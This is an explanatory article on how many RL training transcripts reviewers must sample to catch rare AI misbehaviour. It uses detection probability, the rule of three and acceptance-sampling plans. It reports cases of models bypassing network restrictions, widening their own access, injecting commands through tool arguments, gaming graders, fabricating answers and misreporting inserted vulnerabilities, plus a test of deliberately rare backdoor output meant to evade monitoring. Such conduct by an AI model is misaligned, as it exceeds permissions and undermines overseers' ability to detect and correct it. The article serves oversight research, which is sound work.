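# How many training transcripts people must read to catch a rare behaviour

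## What is sampled, and how rare the behaviours found in training have been

Developers use reinforcement learning to train large language models. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a reference answer or another model. An *episode* is one attempt at one task. A *transcript* is the written record of an episode, including the task and the model's reasoning, actions and output.

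Developers read transcripts because a score doesn't show how the model earned it. A coding model that deletes the failing tests can score as well as one that fixes the bug. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a loophole in a way that goes against the spirit of the task. Since training strengthens whatever scores well, a hack that nobody spots can become more common.

Training can produce far more transcripts than one person could read. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a *System Card* (2026), a document in which a developer describes the tests it ran before release. According to the card, Anthropic screened 15% of the reinforcement-learning transcripts automatically and had a language model summarise more than a million. If those two figures describe the same set, the whole run produced more than 6.6 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person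 working 2,000 hours a year would need more than five hundred years to read them.

In a *spot check*, someone reads a small sample of transcripts and looks for conduct that the developer does not want. Anthropic reports that experts reviewed "hundreds" of transcripts by hand across the whole Opus 5 assessment. They chose the transcripts by various means, and not all of them necessarily came from training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, gives the count as "hundreds or thousands" and reports that the whole assessment took over a hundred hours of expert time. At ten minutes per transcript, a hundred hours spent only on reading would cover six hundred transcripts.

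### Whether people would notice

Reward hacks often look odd in a transcript. If a model deleted tests in every third episode, almost anyone who read a dozen transcripts would notice. This lends some support to an argument that some people find reassuring, that developers watch their models during training, so somebody would see a model reaching its goal by perverse means and repair the grader before the model reached users.

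If a hack occurs once in ten thousand episodes, someone who reads a thousand transcripts at random has about a one in ten chance of seeing it, and might not recognise it. Whether people would notice a hack therefore depends partly on how many transcripts they read and how often it occurs. Claiming that they would notice, without giving those two numbers, leaves out most of the argument.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a reason for scepticism: testing before release involves far fewer queries than a model will answer afterwards. A model that inserted security backdoors into code rarely enough would probably go unnoticed in training and testing, but would very probably insert one at some point after release. At a made-up rate of one in a million attempts, 300,000 transcripts would contain 0.3 instances on average, while a hundred million conversations with users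 would contain a hundred.

### Before the reading and after it

A behaviour's *base rate*, p, is the share of all episodes in which it occurs. Suppose that in 100 episodes of a small run of 10,000, the model deletes a test that it should have made pass. The base rate is 1%, but nobody at the developer knows this. A researcher plans to read 50 randomly chosen transcripts. Assume for now that she recognises every deletion she reads.

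Before she starts, she can calculate her chance of finding at least one deletion. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of episodes, each transcript has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 50 are clean is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Her chance of finding at least one deletion is therefore about 40%. This is the *detection probability*, the chance, calculated before reading, that a check finds at least one instance of the behaviour at a given base rate. The base rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Her plan's detection probability is above 99% if the base rate is 10%, but only about 5% if it is 0.1%.

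Suppose she has read the 50 transcripts and found no deletions. If the base rate were 10%, a sample of 50 would be empty only about once in 200 tries, so she can rule that rate out with some confidence. She can't rule out a rate of 1%, because six in ten samples would then be empty. Many people use as a cutoff the rate at which an empty sample would turn up 5% of the time, which for 50 transcripts is about 5.8%. This is her *upper bound* at 95% confidence. An upper bound is the highest base rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with what the finished check found. She may report that deletions probably occur in fewer than about 6% of episodes, even though the run contains a hundred of them.

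The detection probability and the upper bound measure different things and are easy to confuse. A developer who claims that a check "would have caught" some behaviour is relying on a detection probability, and the claim means little unless the developer states the assumed base rate. Once the transcripts have been read, that probability describes only the plan. The researcher can then report an upper bound on how often the behaviour occurs or, if the reading turned up a deletion, that the behaviour does occur.

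### The rates in Anthropic's training reviews

Measured base rates for planning such a check are hard to find, because someone has to review a great many episodes to get them. Several come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered in April 2026 only to a limited group of partners.

Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, condensed them with "recursive summarization" tools, which shorten a long text in stages, and then rated each summary for how surprising or concerning the behaviour in it was. Several researchers read these summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. They were presumably drawn to transcripts whose summaries looked bad, so they were much more likely to find a rare behaviour than someone opening transcripts at random.

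In the most notable finding, the model occasionally bypassed the network restrictions in its training environment and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut through the task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of all training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every instance Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task. Mythos Preview had used the same technique in a separate audit, when an investigator model explicitly asked it to find such a bypass. A behaviour's low rate in training is therefore a poor measure of a model's ability to do it.

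A broader behaviour, in which the model responded to obstacles by widening its own access, was more frequent. The summarising tool flagged it in about 0.2% of episodes. The model reached a command line from a restricted graphical interface, injected commands through the arguments of its tool calls, or recovered information that had been deliberately hidden for the task. Prompting models to avoid such actions did not always work.

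Below these, Anthropic lists behaviours without percentages. Most were familiar from earlier models, such as citing sources the model had not consulted, or inventing missing input data and carrying on. One entry describes a single case in which the model began a task involving harmful content, recognised this partway through and reversed its own work. A machine review of several hundred thousand transcripts can evidently find a single case, but someone reading a few hundred at random would be very unlikely to find it.

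In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported a review of the same design and similar size, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the summariser. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model reasoned about what would please a grader, even where that conflicted with what the task asked for. It guessed what a hidden test would catch and chose its submission to suit. It worked out a scoring metric from a stated baseline score and then optimised against that metric. At times it presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Much of the evidence is in the model's reasoning, so a reader who looked only at the final output would have missed it. Anthropic describes the behaviour as an increase over earlier models, but it bases the comparison on what its researchers had "anecdotally found", so the 0.1% does not establish a trend.

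The table turns these four rates into what a person could expect to meet in 500 transcripts drawn at random.

| Model | Behaviour | Share of training episodes | Roughly one episode in | Average number in 500 random transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Widening its own access when blocked | 0.2% | 500 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Speculating about a grader against the task's intent | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
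| Mythos Preview | Attempting to get round network restrictions | 0.05% | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| Mythos Preview | Succeeding in the attempt | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.05 |

The reviews since then have varied a good deal in size. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of June, the company sampled only several tens of thousands of transcripts for Claude Sonnet 5. A behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of episodes would show up about three times in 30,000 transcripts, and a reader might dismiss so few cases as oddities. Anthropic describes its findings with examples but gives no percentages. The model's reasoning had many more "glitchy" passages, with stray characters from other scripts. It also fabricated information more often. In one case, it was asked for the price of three water heaters and told to reply with only a number. It answered $8,400, though it had no way to look up the price. The Opus 5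 review of July covered more than a million transcripts. Anthropic found a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning.

### How far to trust the percentages

All four rates in the table come from an automated review, and Anthropic does not give the summariser's recall, the share of true instances that it flags. If the summariser missed half of the cases in which Mythos Preview widened its access, and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.4%, not 0.2%. False alarms would make the reported rate too high. Anthropic also does not state, for Mythos Preview or for Opus 4.8, how many of the transcripts behind these findings its researchers read in full. The percentages are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

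A rate over all training episodes includes many in which the behaviour could hardly arise, such as a maths problem that the model solves without tools. The rate must therefore be higher than 0.05% among episodes where the model had reason to try to get round a network restriction, although Anthropic calls the behaviour rare even where it could have worked and helped.

In the Opus 4.5 review, Anthropic found unfaithful or deceptive reasoning on roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions used in training. Typically the model converged on one answer in its reasoning and then submitted another. Anthropic's best guess was that the model recognised particular problems and returned the correct answer even though its reasoning had led to a different one. The 1% is a share of one kind of task, so it isn't directly comparable with the much lower rates in the table. If such questions made up,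 for illustration, a tenth of all episodes, they would add 0.1 percentage points to the base rate over the whole run. Anyone using a published rate as p when planning a check needs to know which episodes it counts.

### What the rates do to the dispute

With those cautions, the figures partly support both sides. Anthropic's researchers noticed Mythos Preview achieving its goals in perverse ways, including a behaviour found in only one episode in ten thousand, but they had a language model read several hundred thousand transcripts. If they had instead read 500 at random themselves, they would have had about a 95% chance of seeing no successful network bypass. The claim that people would notice is fair for common misbehaviour, and for some rare misbehaviour when a machine does most of the reading, but at the rates in the table it is wrong for people reading a few hundred random transcripts.

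A shorter check on the same model went less well. Before letting staff use an early version of Mythos Preview as an agent on internal systems, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for about a dozen kinds of test, including a review of recent behaviour in the training environments. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic observed the most concerning behaviours only later, while monitoring internal use. It says this was partly because many of the worst behaviours are rare, so spotting them takes a large number of transcripts. It also cites the difficulty of simulating very long sessions, the narrow range of situations that a small group of testers could provide, and a deadline that drew attention to blatant failures. The case supports the sceptics, but it doesn't show how much a bigger sample alone would have helped.

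When Anthropic monitored that internal use, it found rates well below those from training. Attempts to circumvent restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%, or fewer than one in 500,000. For example, earlier versions of the model that were asked to find vulnerabilities in a piece of software inserted some and then presented them as already there. A completion is a single response and an episode may contain many, so these figures do not carry over directly to training transcripts, but they do show how rare serious misconduct can be. At a rate of one in 500,000, a sample of 300,000 completions would more likely than not contain no instances.

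As far as anyone could tell, none of the models behind these rates was trying to keep its behaviour rare. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested whether a model could do so on purpose. The testers told the model how many times they would invoke it and that 10% of the invocations would be monitored tests. It had to output the word "BACKDOOR" at least once in the unmonitored part and never in the tests, without a random number generator. When it could not reason privately, it failed at anything beyond a trivially small number of invocations. With private reasoning, it succeeded 63.3% of the time at 1,000 invocations. The highest possible success rate at that size is about 70% if every invocation independently outputs the word at the same fixed rate, and reaching it requires a rate of roughly one in 390. At that rate, the word appears in none of the 100 monitored transcripts 77% of the time. Anthropic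 calls the test somewhat of a toy because it leaves out some of what matters in the real threat. It also considers the private reasoning unrealistic for current models, whose reasoning is easy to monitor, and does not expect Opus 4.5 to be capable of such behaviour deliberately.

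## How many transcripts to read when drawing at random

Anyone planning a random check has to choose a *target rate*, the lowest base rate at which the check should still have a good chance of finding an instance. Once the planner has also decided what counts as a good chance, a short formula gives the number of transcripts to read. The number of episodes in the run hardly affects the formula, though it matters a great deal when choosing the target rate.

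### Choosing the target rate

A behaviour with a base rate of 0.01% will occur about 1,000 times in a run of ten million episodes, and about five times in a run of 50,000. A planner can therefore set the highest acceptable rate by deciding how many instances could occur without serious consequences and dividing by the number of episodes.

The number of transcripts to read depends on how much harm one instance of the behaviour does. Citing a source the model has not opened does little damage, so a developer might tolerate 100,000 instances in ten million episodes, which makes the target rate 1%. But a single escape from the model's restricted network could affect computers unrelated to the training. If the developer can tolerate only 100 escapes, the target rate is 0.001%, and someone must read about a thousand times as many transcripts. A rate that is tolerable early in a run may also rise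 later, because training strengthens whatever scores well.

Plant inspectors at ports have long had to choose a target rate too, because they can seldom open every box in a shipment. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) is a treaty under which more than 180 parties try to keep pests from spreading through trade. Its *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) calls the target rate the "level of detection" and gives three grounds for setting it. An authority can base it on the level of infestation at which the risk becomes unacceptable, on how well earlier treatments have worked, or on a judgment that inspecting more intensively would be impractical.

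All three apply to transcripts too, but the last needs some care. A team with time to read 300 transcripts has in effect chosen a target rate of 1%, whether or not that is low enough for the behaviour it is worried about. That may be the best the team can do, but it should say that it based the target on the time it had, because people who hear about the check will otherwise assume that it based the target on the risk.

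The IPPC also points out that a fixed percentage lets more infested units through as shipments grow. For example, 1% of 1,000 units is 10, and 1% of 10,000 is 100. An authority that wants to limit the number of infested units has to lower the percentage for larger shipments. Likewise, a developer whose training runs grow tenfold tolerates ten times as many instances of the behaviour if it keeps the same target rate.

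### From the target rate to a number of transcripts

The earlier calculation for 50 transcripts works for any number. At a base rate of p, a transcript drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so n are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The detection probability is what remains:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To find how many transcripts a check needs, the planner fixes the detection probability at some value D and solves for n. The chance of an all-clean sample must be no more than 1 − D. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

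n ≥ ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 1% of episodes, a person must read 299 transcripts. Dividing ln 0.05 (−2.996) by ln 0.99 (−0.01005) gives 298.07, which is rounded up because 298 transcripts would give slightly less than a 95% chance.

| Target rate | One episode in | Transcripts for a 95% chance | Transcripts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5 | 36 | 56 |
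| 1% | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 5,990 | 9,209 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The last four rates are the ones Anthropic reported for behaviours in the training of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

When the target rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so each number in the 95% column is roughly 3/p. For a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes, someone must read about 3,000 transcripts, or about 6,000 if it occurs once in 2,000.

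If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 transcripts, a random sample must contain about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one instance. A sample of 1,000 contains one instance on average, but some such samples contain two or three and about 37% contain none.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. The IPPC describes it as common and notes that inspectors using it will, on average, miss one in twenty of the shipments they meant to stop. It suggests that authorities might require a higher level for goods that people will plant than for goods they will eat. Going from 95% to 99% requires reading about 50% more transcripts.

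A less arbitrary way to choose is to consider how bad a miss would be. Kaur (2026) does this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests in which evaluators try to draw harmful outputs from a model before its release. Suppose the evaluators start out thinking the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. They should then release the model only if a clean result cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of at least a hundred.

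The 99% column meets that standard in the simplest case, where the model either misbehaves at the target rate or never does. A model that never misbehaves always gives a clean sample, while one that misbehaves at the target rate does so 1% of the time, so a clean sample is 100 times as likely from the first model. With the 95% column, it is only 20 times as likely. Kaur considers a harder case, where the evidence must distinguish a model at the target rate from one at half that rate. That takes 915 clean trials for a target rate of 1% and 9,204 for 0.1%, about twice the figures in the 99% column.

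Assuming, for illustration, ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 500 hours to read the 2,995 transcripts in the 0.1% row, or twelve and a half weeks of full-time work. A team of ten could do it in a little over a week. The 0.01% row would take one person about two and a half years. The real time depends on the material, because a short maths answer might take a minute to read and a long session with many tool calls might take an hour.

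### What a reader of 100 transcripts can catch

Often the number of transcripts comes first, because somebody has a free afternoon or a fixed budget. The same formula then gives the chance of catching behaviours of various rates. For a reader who draws 100 transcripts at random:

| Base rate | Chance of at least one instance in 100 transcripts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
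| 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |

Even when a behaviour appears in 1% of transcripts, more than a third of random samples of 100 transcripts contain no instance of it. Graves (2025) gives the same example in a tutorial on rare events in drug trials, where a trial with 100 patients has a 36.6% chance of showing no instance of a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred.

At the bottom of the table, the chance of catching the behaviour is almost exactly the number of transcripts times the base rate. At a base rate of 0.01%, a second reader with another 100 transcripts nearly doubles the chance, from 1.0% to 2.0%. Returns diminish only once the chance is already high. Reading more than 100 transcripts therefore still helps with a rare behaviour, but a team will need to read a great deal more to have a good chance of catching it.

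A sample with no cases of a rare behaviour can easily be mistaken for evidence that the behaviour never occurs. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) examined how AI models behave when a tool occasionally fails. The experimenters made the tool fail at random, at rates they had set, and ran 50 trials in each group. At the three lowest rates, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, the tool did not fail once in any of 90 groups. This is close to what the formula predicts, since 50 trials contain no failures 95.1% of the time at 0.1% and 99.5% of the time at 0.01%. The experimenters knew the true rates, so they could attribute the absence of failures to the sample size, but someone reading training transcripts doesn't know the true rate of the behaviour they are looking for.

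Larger tests can also miss rare behaviour. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, contains 520 of them. Kaur calculates that a model which responds harmfully to one such prompt in a thousand would still get through all 520 without a harmful answer 59.4% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets in the comparison has 2,100 prompts, and the same model would pass it 12.2% of the time. A test the size of AdvBench is quite good at catching common faults, since a model that responds harmfully to 1% of such prompts would pass it only about once in 200 tries.

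### The bound after an empty sample

After an empty sample, n is known and p is the unknown. The 95% upper bound comes from the same equation, with the chance of an all-clean sample set at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving it for p gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean transcripts the exact bound is 2.95%.

A simpler version needs no calculator. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 100 transcripts it gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. The approximation is always higher than the exact bound, so it never makes a check look better than it was. The gap is noticeable only in tiny samples. For ten transcripts, the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%. *The First Positive* (2022) applies the rule to the false-positive rate of a medical test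 and gets 3/13,000, where the exact value is 2.9954/13,000.

The rule comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Drug companies use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not appear in their trials. As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, some surgeons began to claim that their operations had no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication can still happen even if it was absent from a series of operations, and recommended 3/n as the maximum risk for any series of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above 5%, but cannot conclude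 that the rate is zero.

The same equation gives both the bound and the sample size, so a planner can also start from the claim she wants to make and calculate how many transcripts she needs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) does this kind of calculation for a treatment meant to protect patients' hearing during chemotherapy. Up to 31% of patients on an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. To conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the new treatment is below 31%, a pilot study needs seven patients, none of whom may lose hearing. Similarly, to claim "fewer than one episode in a thousand, at 95% confidence", a developer must read 2,995 transcripts without finding a single episode.

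The rule of three limits the underlying rate, but people sometimes use it to predict how many instances a later sample will contain. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises the idea that three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in a future sample. Suppose a reader finds nothing in 1,000 transcripts, and the true rate is at the bound, 0.3%. The next 1,000 transcripts will then contain three instances on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

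### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Other sources give different bounds for the same sample with no events. *Detecting a single event*, a handout by the health statistician Bland, gives a 95% limit of 3.6% for no events in 100 cases, while the formula above gives a 95% limit of 2.95%. Both are correct.

A *two-sided* interval splits the 5% allowance for error equally between a lower limit and an upper limit. The upper limit is the rate of the behaviour at which a sample would contain no instances 2.5% of the time. A *one-sided* interval uses the whole 5% for the upper limit. *How many to sample?* (Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth, 2019), a guide to monitoring animal welfare, argues that one-sided intervals suit cases where a rule requires harm to stay below some threshold. A transcript check that finds nothing is such a case. Its lower limit is zero with either interval, so there is no need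 to set aside 2.5% for it.

The confidence level varies as well as the number of sides. The bounds below are all for a sample with no instances.

| Kind of bound | An empty sample turns up at this rate | Approximate bound | Exact bound for 100 transcripts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 90% | 10% of the time | 2.3/n | 2.28% | SignalCount |
| One-sided, 95% | 5% of the time | 3.0/n | 2.95% | Rule of three; Kaur |
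| Two-sided, 95% | 2.5% of the time | 3.7/n | 3.62% | Bland |
| Two-sided, 99% | 0.5% of the time | 5.3/n | 5.16% | Five-Nines study |

The first row comes from *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a large collection meet a criterion. When its sample contains no match, the system reports an upper limit of 2.303/n or 1%, whichever is higher. The last row fits *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of how often language models fail at easy maths problems. For a model with no failures in one million attempts, the study reports an upper limit of 5.3 in a million, whereas the rule of three would give 3 in a million.

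To bring the upper limit down to 1%, a one-sided 95% bound takes 299 clean transcripts and a two-sided one takes 368. Bland gives 350 instead of 368, apparently because his table rounds the limit to two figures. Someone comparing two developers' claims should first convert them to the same kind of bound, because otherwise a developer who read fewer transcripts can seem to have checked more thoroughly. From here on, bounds are one-sided and at 95% unless the text states otherwise.

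### Why the size of the run hardly matters

For a given target rate, a run of ten million episodes needs about the same size of random sample as a run of 100,000. The chance that each draw is a bad transcript equals the share of bad transcripts, which is the same in both runs.

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ does simplify one thing. It treats every draw as if the reader had put the previous transcript back, whereas nobody would knowingly read the same transcript twice. The exact calculation uses the *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes draws without replacement. If K of N transcripts contain the behaviour, the chance that n draws all miss it is a product of n fractions:

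(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The first fraction is 1 − p. Each later one is a little smaller, because removing a clean transcript raises the share of bad ones among those left. A sample with no bad transcripts is therefore slightly less likely than the simple formula predicts, so a bound based on that formula is conservative, as *SignalCount* notes.

The effect is tiny in a run of ten million episodes with 1,000 bad ones. After a reader has removed 29,900 clean transcripts, the share of bad ones among the rest has risen from 0.01% to 0.01003%. The exact calculation gives about 29,900 transcripts, which is less than 0.2% below the simple formula's 29,956.

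In a small run the effect is real. Take 1,000 episodes with 10 bad ones. After 200 clean draws, 10 of the remaining 800 are bad, and the share has risen from 1% to 1.25%. The reader needs about 258 transcripts where the simple formula asks for 299. The IPPC has tabulated such figures for shipments of many sizes, and they apply equally to training runs:

| Episodes in the run | Transcripts for a 95% chance at 1% | Transcripts for a 95% chance at 0.1% |
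|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 2,950 |
| 200,000 or more | 298 | 2,972 |
| Simple formula, any size | 299 | 2,995 |

The figure of 950 is the extreme case. At a rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 episodes contains one bad transcript, and a reader must read 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of including it. Statisticians call the adjustment for small runs a *finite-population correction*. The IPPC advises using it when the sample is more than 5% of the whole, while Hampton and colleagues treat the simple formula as adequate up to about 10%. A human reader is unlikely to reach either limit in a large training run.

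The size of the run matters again if the planner's target is a number of instances. Let f be the *sampling fraction*, the share of all episodes whose transcripts a person reads. The reader misses each instance with probability 1 − f, and misses all K instances with probability of about (1 − f)ᴷ. To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs ten times in the run, the reader must cover about 26% of it. That is 258 transcripts out of 1,000, or about 2.6 million out of ten million. People can't read millions of transcripts, so they can't rely on random draws to catch a behaviour that occurs ten times in a large run.

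Some checks cover a fixed fraction of transcripts, such as one in a thousand. The IPPC warns that inspecting a fixed fraction of each shipment gives inconsistent results when shipments vary in size. Inspectors who check 2% of a 100-unit shipment look at two units and have a 19% chance of finding an infestation that affects a tenth of the units. In a 3,000-unit shipment with the same infestation rate, they look at 60 units and the chance is 99.8%. Similarly, reading 0.1% of transcripts means reading 100 from a run of 100,000 and 10,000 from a run of ten million. For a behaviour with a base rate of 0.1%, the first check has a 9.5% chance of finding it and the second is almost certain to. The chance depends on the number of transcripts read, so a developer who reports only the percentage leaves out a figure needed to calculate it.

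### What the figures assume

The calculations rest on three assumptions:

- The reader draws transcripts at random from the whole run.
- Each transcript she draws is an independent chance of meeting the behaviour.
- She recognises every instance she reads.

To draw transcripts at random, people usually number every episode in the run and pick with a random-number generator. The IPPC distinguishes this from haphazard sampling, in which inspectors take whatever is at hand and believe they have no preference. Someone browsing transcripts may avoid the longest ones without noticing, and a model has more opportunities to misbehave in a long session. Taking every thousandth transcript from a random starting point is easier and usually works as well, but it can give a biased sample if the episodes follow a pattern that matches the interval, such as a set of tasks that repeats every thousand episodes.

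If a reader draws individual transcripts at random from a finished run, the draws are largely independent, even if all the misbehaviour is in one part of the run. They are not independent if she saves effort by taking whole batches, or many attempts at the same task, because transcripts that share an environment tend to either all contain the misbehaviour or all lack it. She may then learn little more from a hundred transcripts than from a handful.

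The third assumption is the most generous. A reader who is tired, or who does not know what a particular hack looks like, can miss the evidence in a transcript, so the sample sizes in the tables are minimums.

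## How many findings should trigger action

A developer who has people read 300 random transcripts should decide before the reading starts what will happen if they find something. Suppose a run passes only if all 300 transcripts are clean. A run in which the behaviour occurs in 1% of episodes then passes about 5% of the time. If the readers find one instance and the team passes the run anyway, having decided that a single instance is probably a fluke, it has in effect switched to a rule that allows one finding. Under that rule, a run with a 1% rate passes about 20% of the time, so the developer can no longer claim a 95% chance of catching such a run.

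Factory inspectors and accountants have used fixed rules of this kind for decades, and much of what they worked out applies to transcripts.

### The acceptance number

In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a few items from a batch and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) defines a *lot* as a collection of pieces from a common source offered for inspection at one time. The *acceptance number*, c, is the largest number of defects the sample may contain for the lot to be accepted. A simple plan consists of the sample size, n, and the acceptance number. For example, "read 300, allow none" is the plan with n = 300 and c = 0.

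The chance that a run passes is the chance that n random transcripts contain c instances or fewer. For c = 0 it is (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. Allowing one finding adds the chance of exactly one instance:

chance of passing with c = 1: (1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots this chance against the base rate. The table gives points on the curves of two plans.

| Base rate | Chance of passing: read 300, allow none | Chance of passing: read 630, allow two |
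|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Both plans catch a 1% rate about 95% of the time, but at a rate of 0.1%, the first plan stops about 26% of runs and the second stops fewer than 3%.

An inspection plan can go wrong in two ways, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines in its handbook page *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* The definitions need little change to fit a transcript check. *Consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a lot so bad that the buyer would not want it. *Producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a lot that was good enough. For "read 300, allow none", with a target rate of 1%, the consumer's risk is 5%. If the developer considers 0.1% acceptable, the producer's risk is 26%. The detection probability at the target rate is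 one minus the consumer's risk.

In factory inspection, accepting a bad batch hurts the buyer and rejecting a good one hurts the seller, so each has a reason to argue about the plan. A developer that checks its own training runs sets the risk of both mistakes itself. A false alarm delays its work, while much of the harm from a miss falls on its users, so it has some incentive to choose a lenient plan.

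Anyone borrowing a published plan should check whether it is built around the defect rate that should usually pass or the rate that should usually fail. The American military standard MIL-STD-105, which spread widely through civilian industry, lists plans by *acceptable quality level*, the rate at which a lot should usually pass. The Department of Defense cancelled the standard in 1995, but the civilian ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 has much the same tables. A developer that looks up 1% in those tables will get a plan designed to let runs with a 1% rate through. This kind of check needs a plan that starts from the rate that should usually fail, as Dodge and Romig's "lot tolerance" tables do. ASTM (2009), a standard reapproved in 2023, also covers plans of this type.

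### The price of allowing a finding

A plan that allows a finding needs a larger sample to give the same protection. For a 95% chance of stopping a run with a 1% rate:

| Findings allowed | Transcripts to read | Chance of stopping a run with a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | 26% |
| 1 | about 475 | 8% |
| 2 | about 630 | 3% |

For a target rate of 0.1%, the sample sizes are about ten times as large: 3,000, 4,750 and 6,300.

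"Allow none" therefore needs the least reading before the decision, but it may need the most reading overall. In Dodge and Romig's factory example, lots contain 1,000 pieces, the inspector wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defects, and the factory's normal defect rate is 0.45%. If the inspector allows no defects, a sample of 75 pieces is enough. But 28.7% of normal lots then fail, and someone has to inspect the other 925 pieces in each of them, so the average is 340 pieces inspected per lot. Allowing two defects raises the sample to 170, but only 4.2% of normal lots fail and the average falls to 205, the lowest of any plan. Allowing six defects requires a sample of 325, which is already above that average.

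The same calculation applies to transcripts, although nobody would read the rest of a large run after a failed check. Suppose the true rate is an acceptable 0.1%, and a failed check leads to an investigation that takes as much work as reading 3,000 transcripts. Including investigations, the three plans in the table then take as much work, on average, as reading about 1,080, 720 and 710 transcripts. If an investigation takes only as much work as reading 500 transcripts, the averages are about 430, 520 and 640. "Allow none" then takes the least work, so a strict rule is practical when responding to a finding takes little work.

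Some industries routinely use strict rules. The SAE aerospace standard *Statistical Product Acceptance Requirements Using Attribute or Variable Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans* draws some of its methods from a book entirely about plans with an acceptance number of zero.

### Reading in stages

A *double* plan allows a second sample when the first is inconclusive. For example, a team reads 350 transcripts. The run passes if the team finds no instances of the behaviour and fails if it finds two or more. If it finds exactly one, the team reads another 165 transcripts, and the run passes only if those contain none.

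At a 1% rate this plan passes a run about 5% of the time, and at 0.1% it stops one about 9% of the time, so its risks are close to those of "read 475, allow one". But at the 0.1% rate, three quarters of runs finish after the first sample, with either no findings or at least two. The average is then about 390 transcripts, almost a fifth fewer than 475. The remaining quarter of runs need a second sample, which brings their total to 515.

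In a double plan, a finding in the first sample still counts after the second is drawn. A team that instead discards a failed sample of 300 transcripts and accepts a clean second one will pass a run with a 1% rate of the behaviour almost 10% of the time, twice the stated risk.

*Sequential* plans take the idea furthest. A University of Rhode Island course text describes an inspector who examines one item at a time and, after each one, accepts the lot, rejects it or takes another. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the theory during the Second World War. His test compares two candidate rates, and after each transcript, the reader updates the ratio of how well each rate explains the transcripts so far.

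The likelihood ratio starts at 1. If the acceptable rate is 0.1% and the unacceptable rate is 1%, each finding multiplies the ratio by 10, because a finding is ten times as likely at the higher rate. Each clean transcript multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, because a clean transcript is slightly less likely at the higher rate. To keep both risks near 5%, the reader fails the run when the ratio reaches 19 (95% divided by 5%) and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

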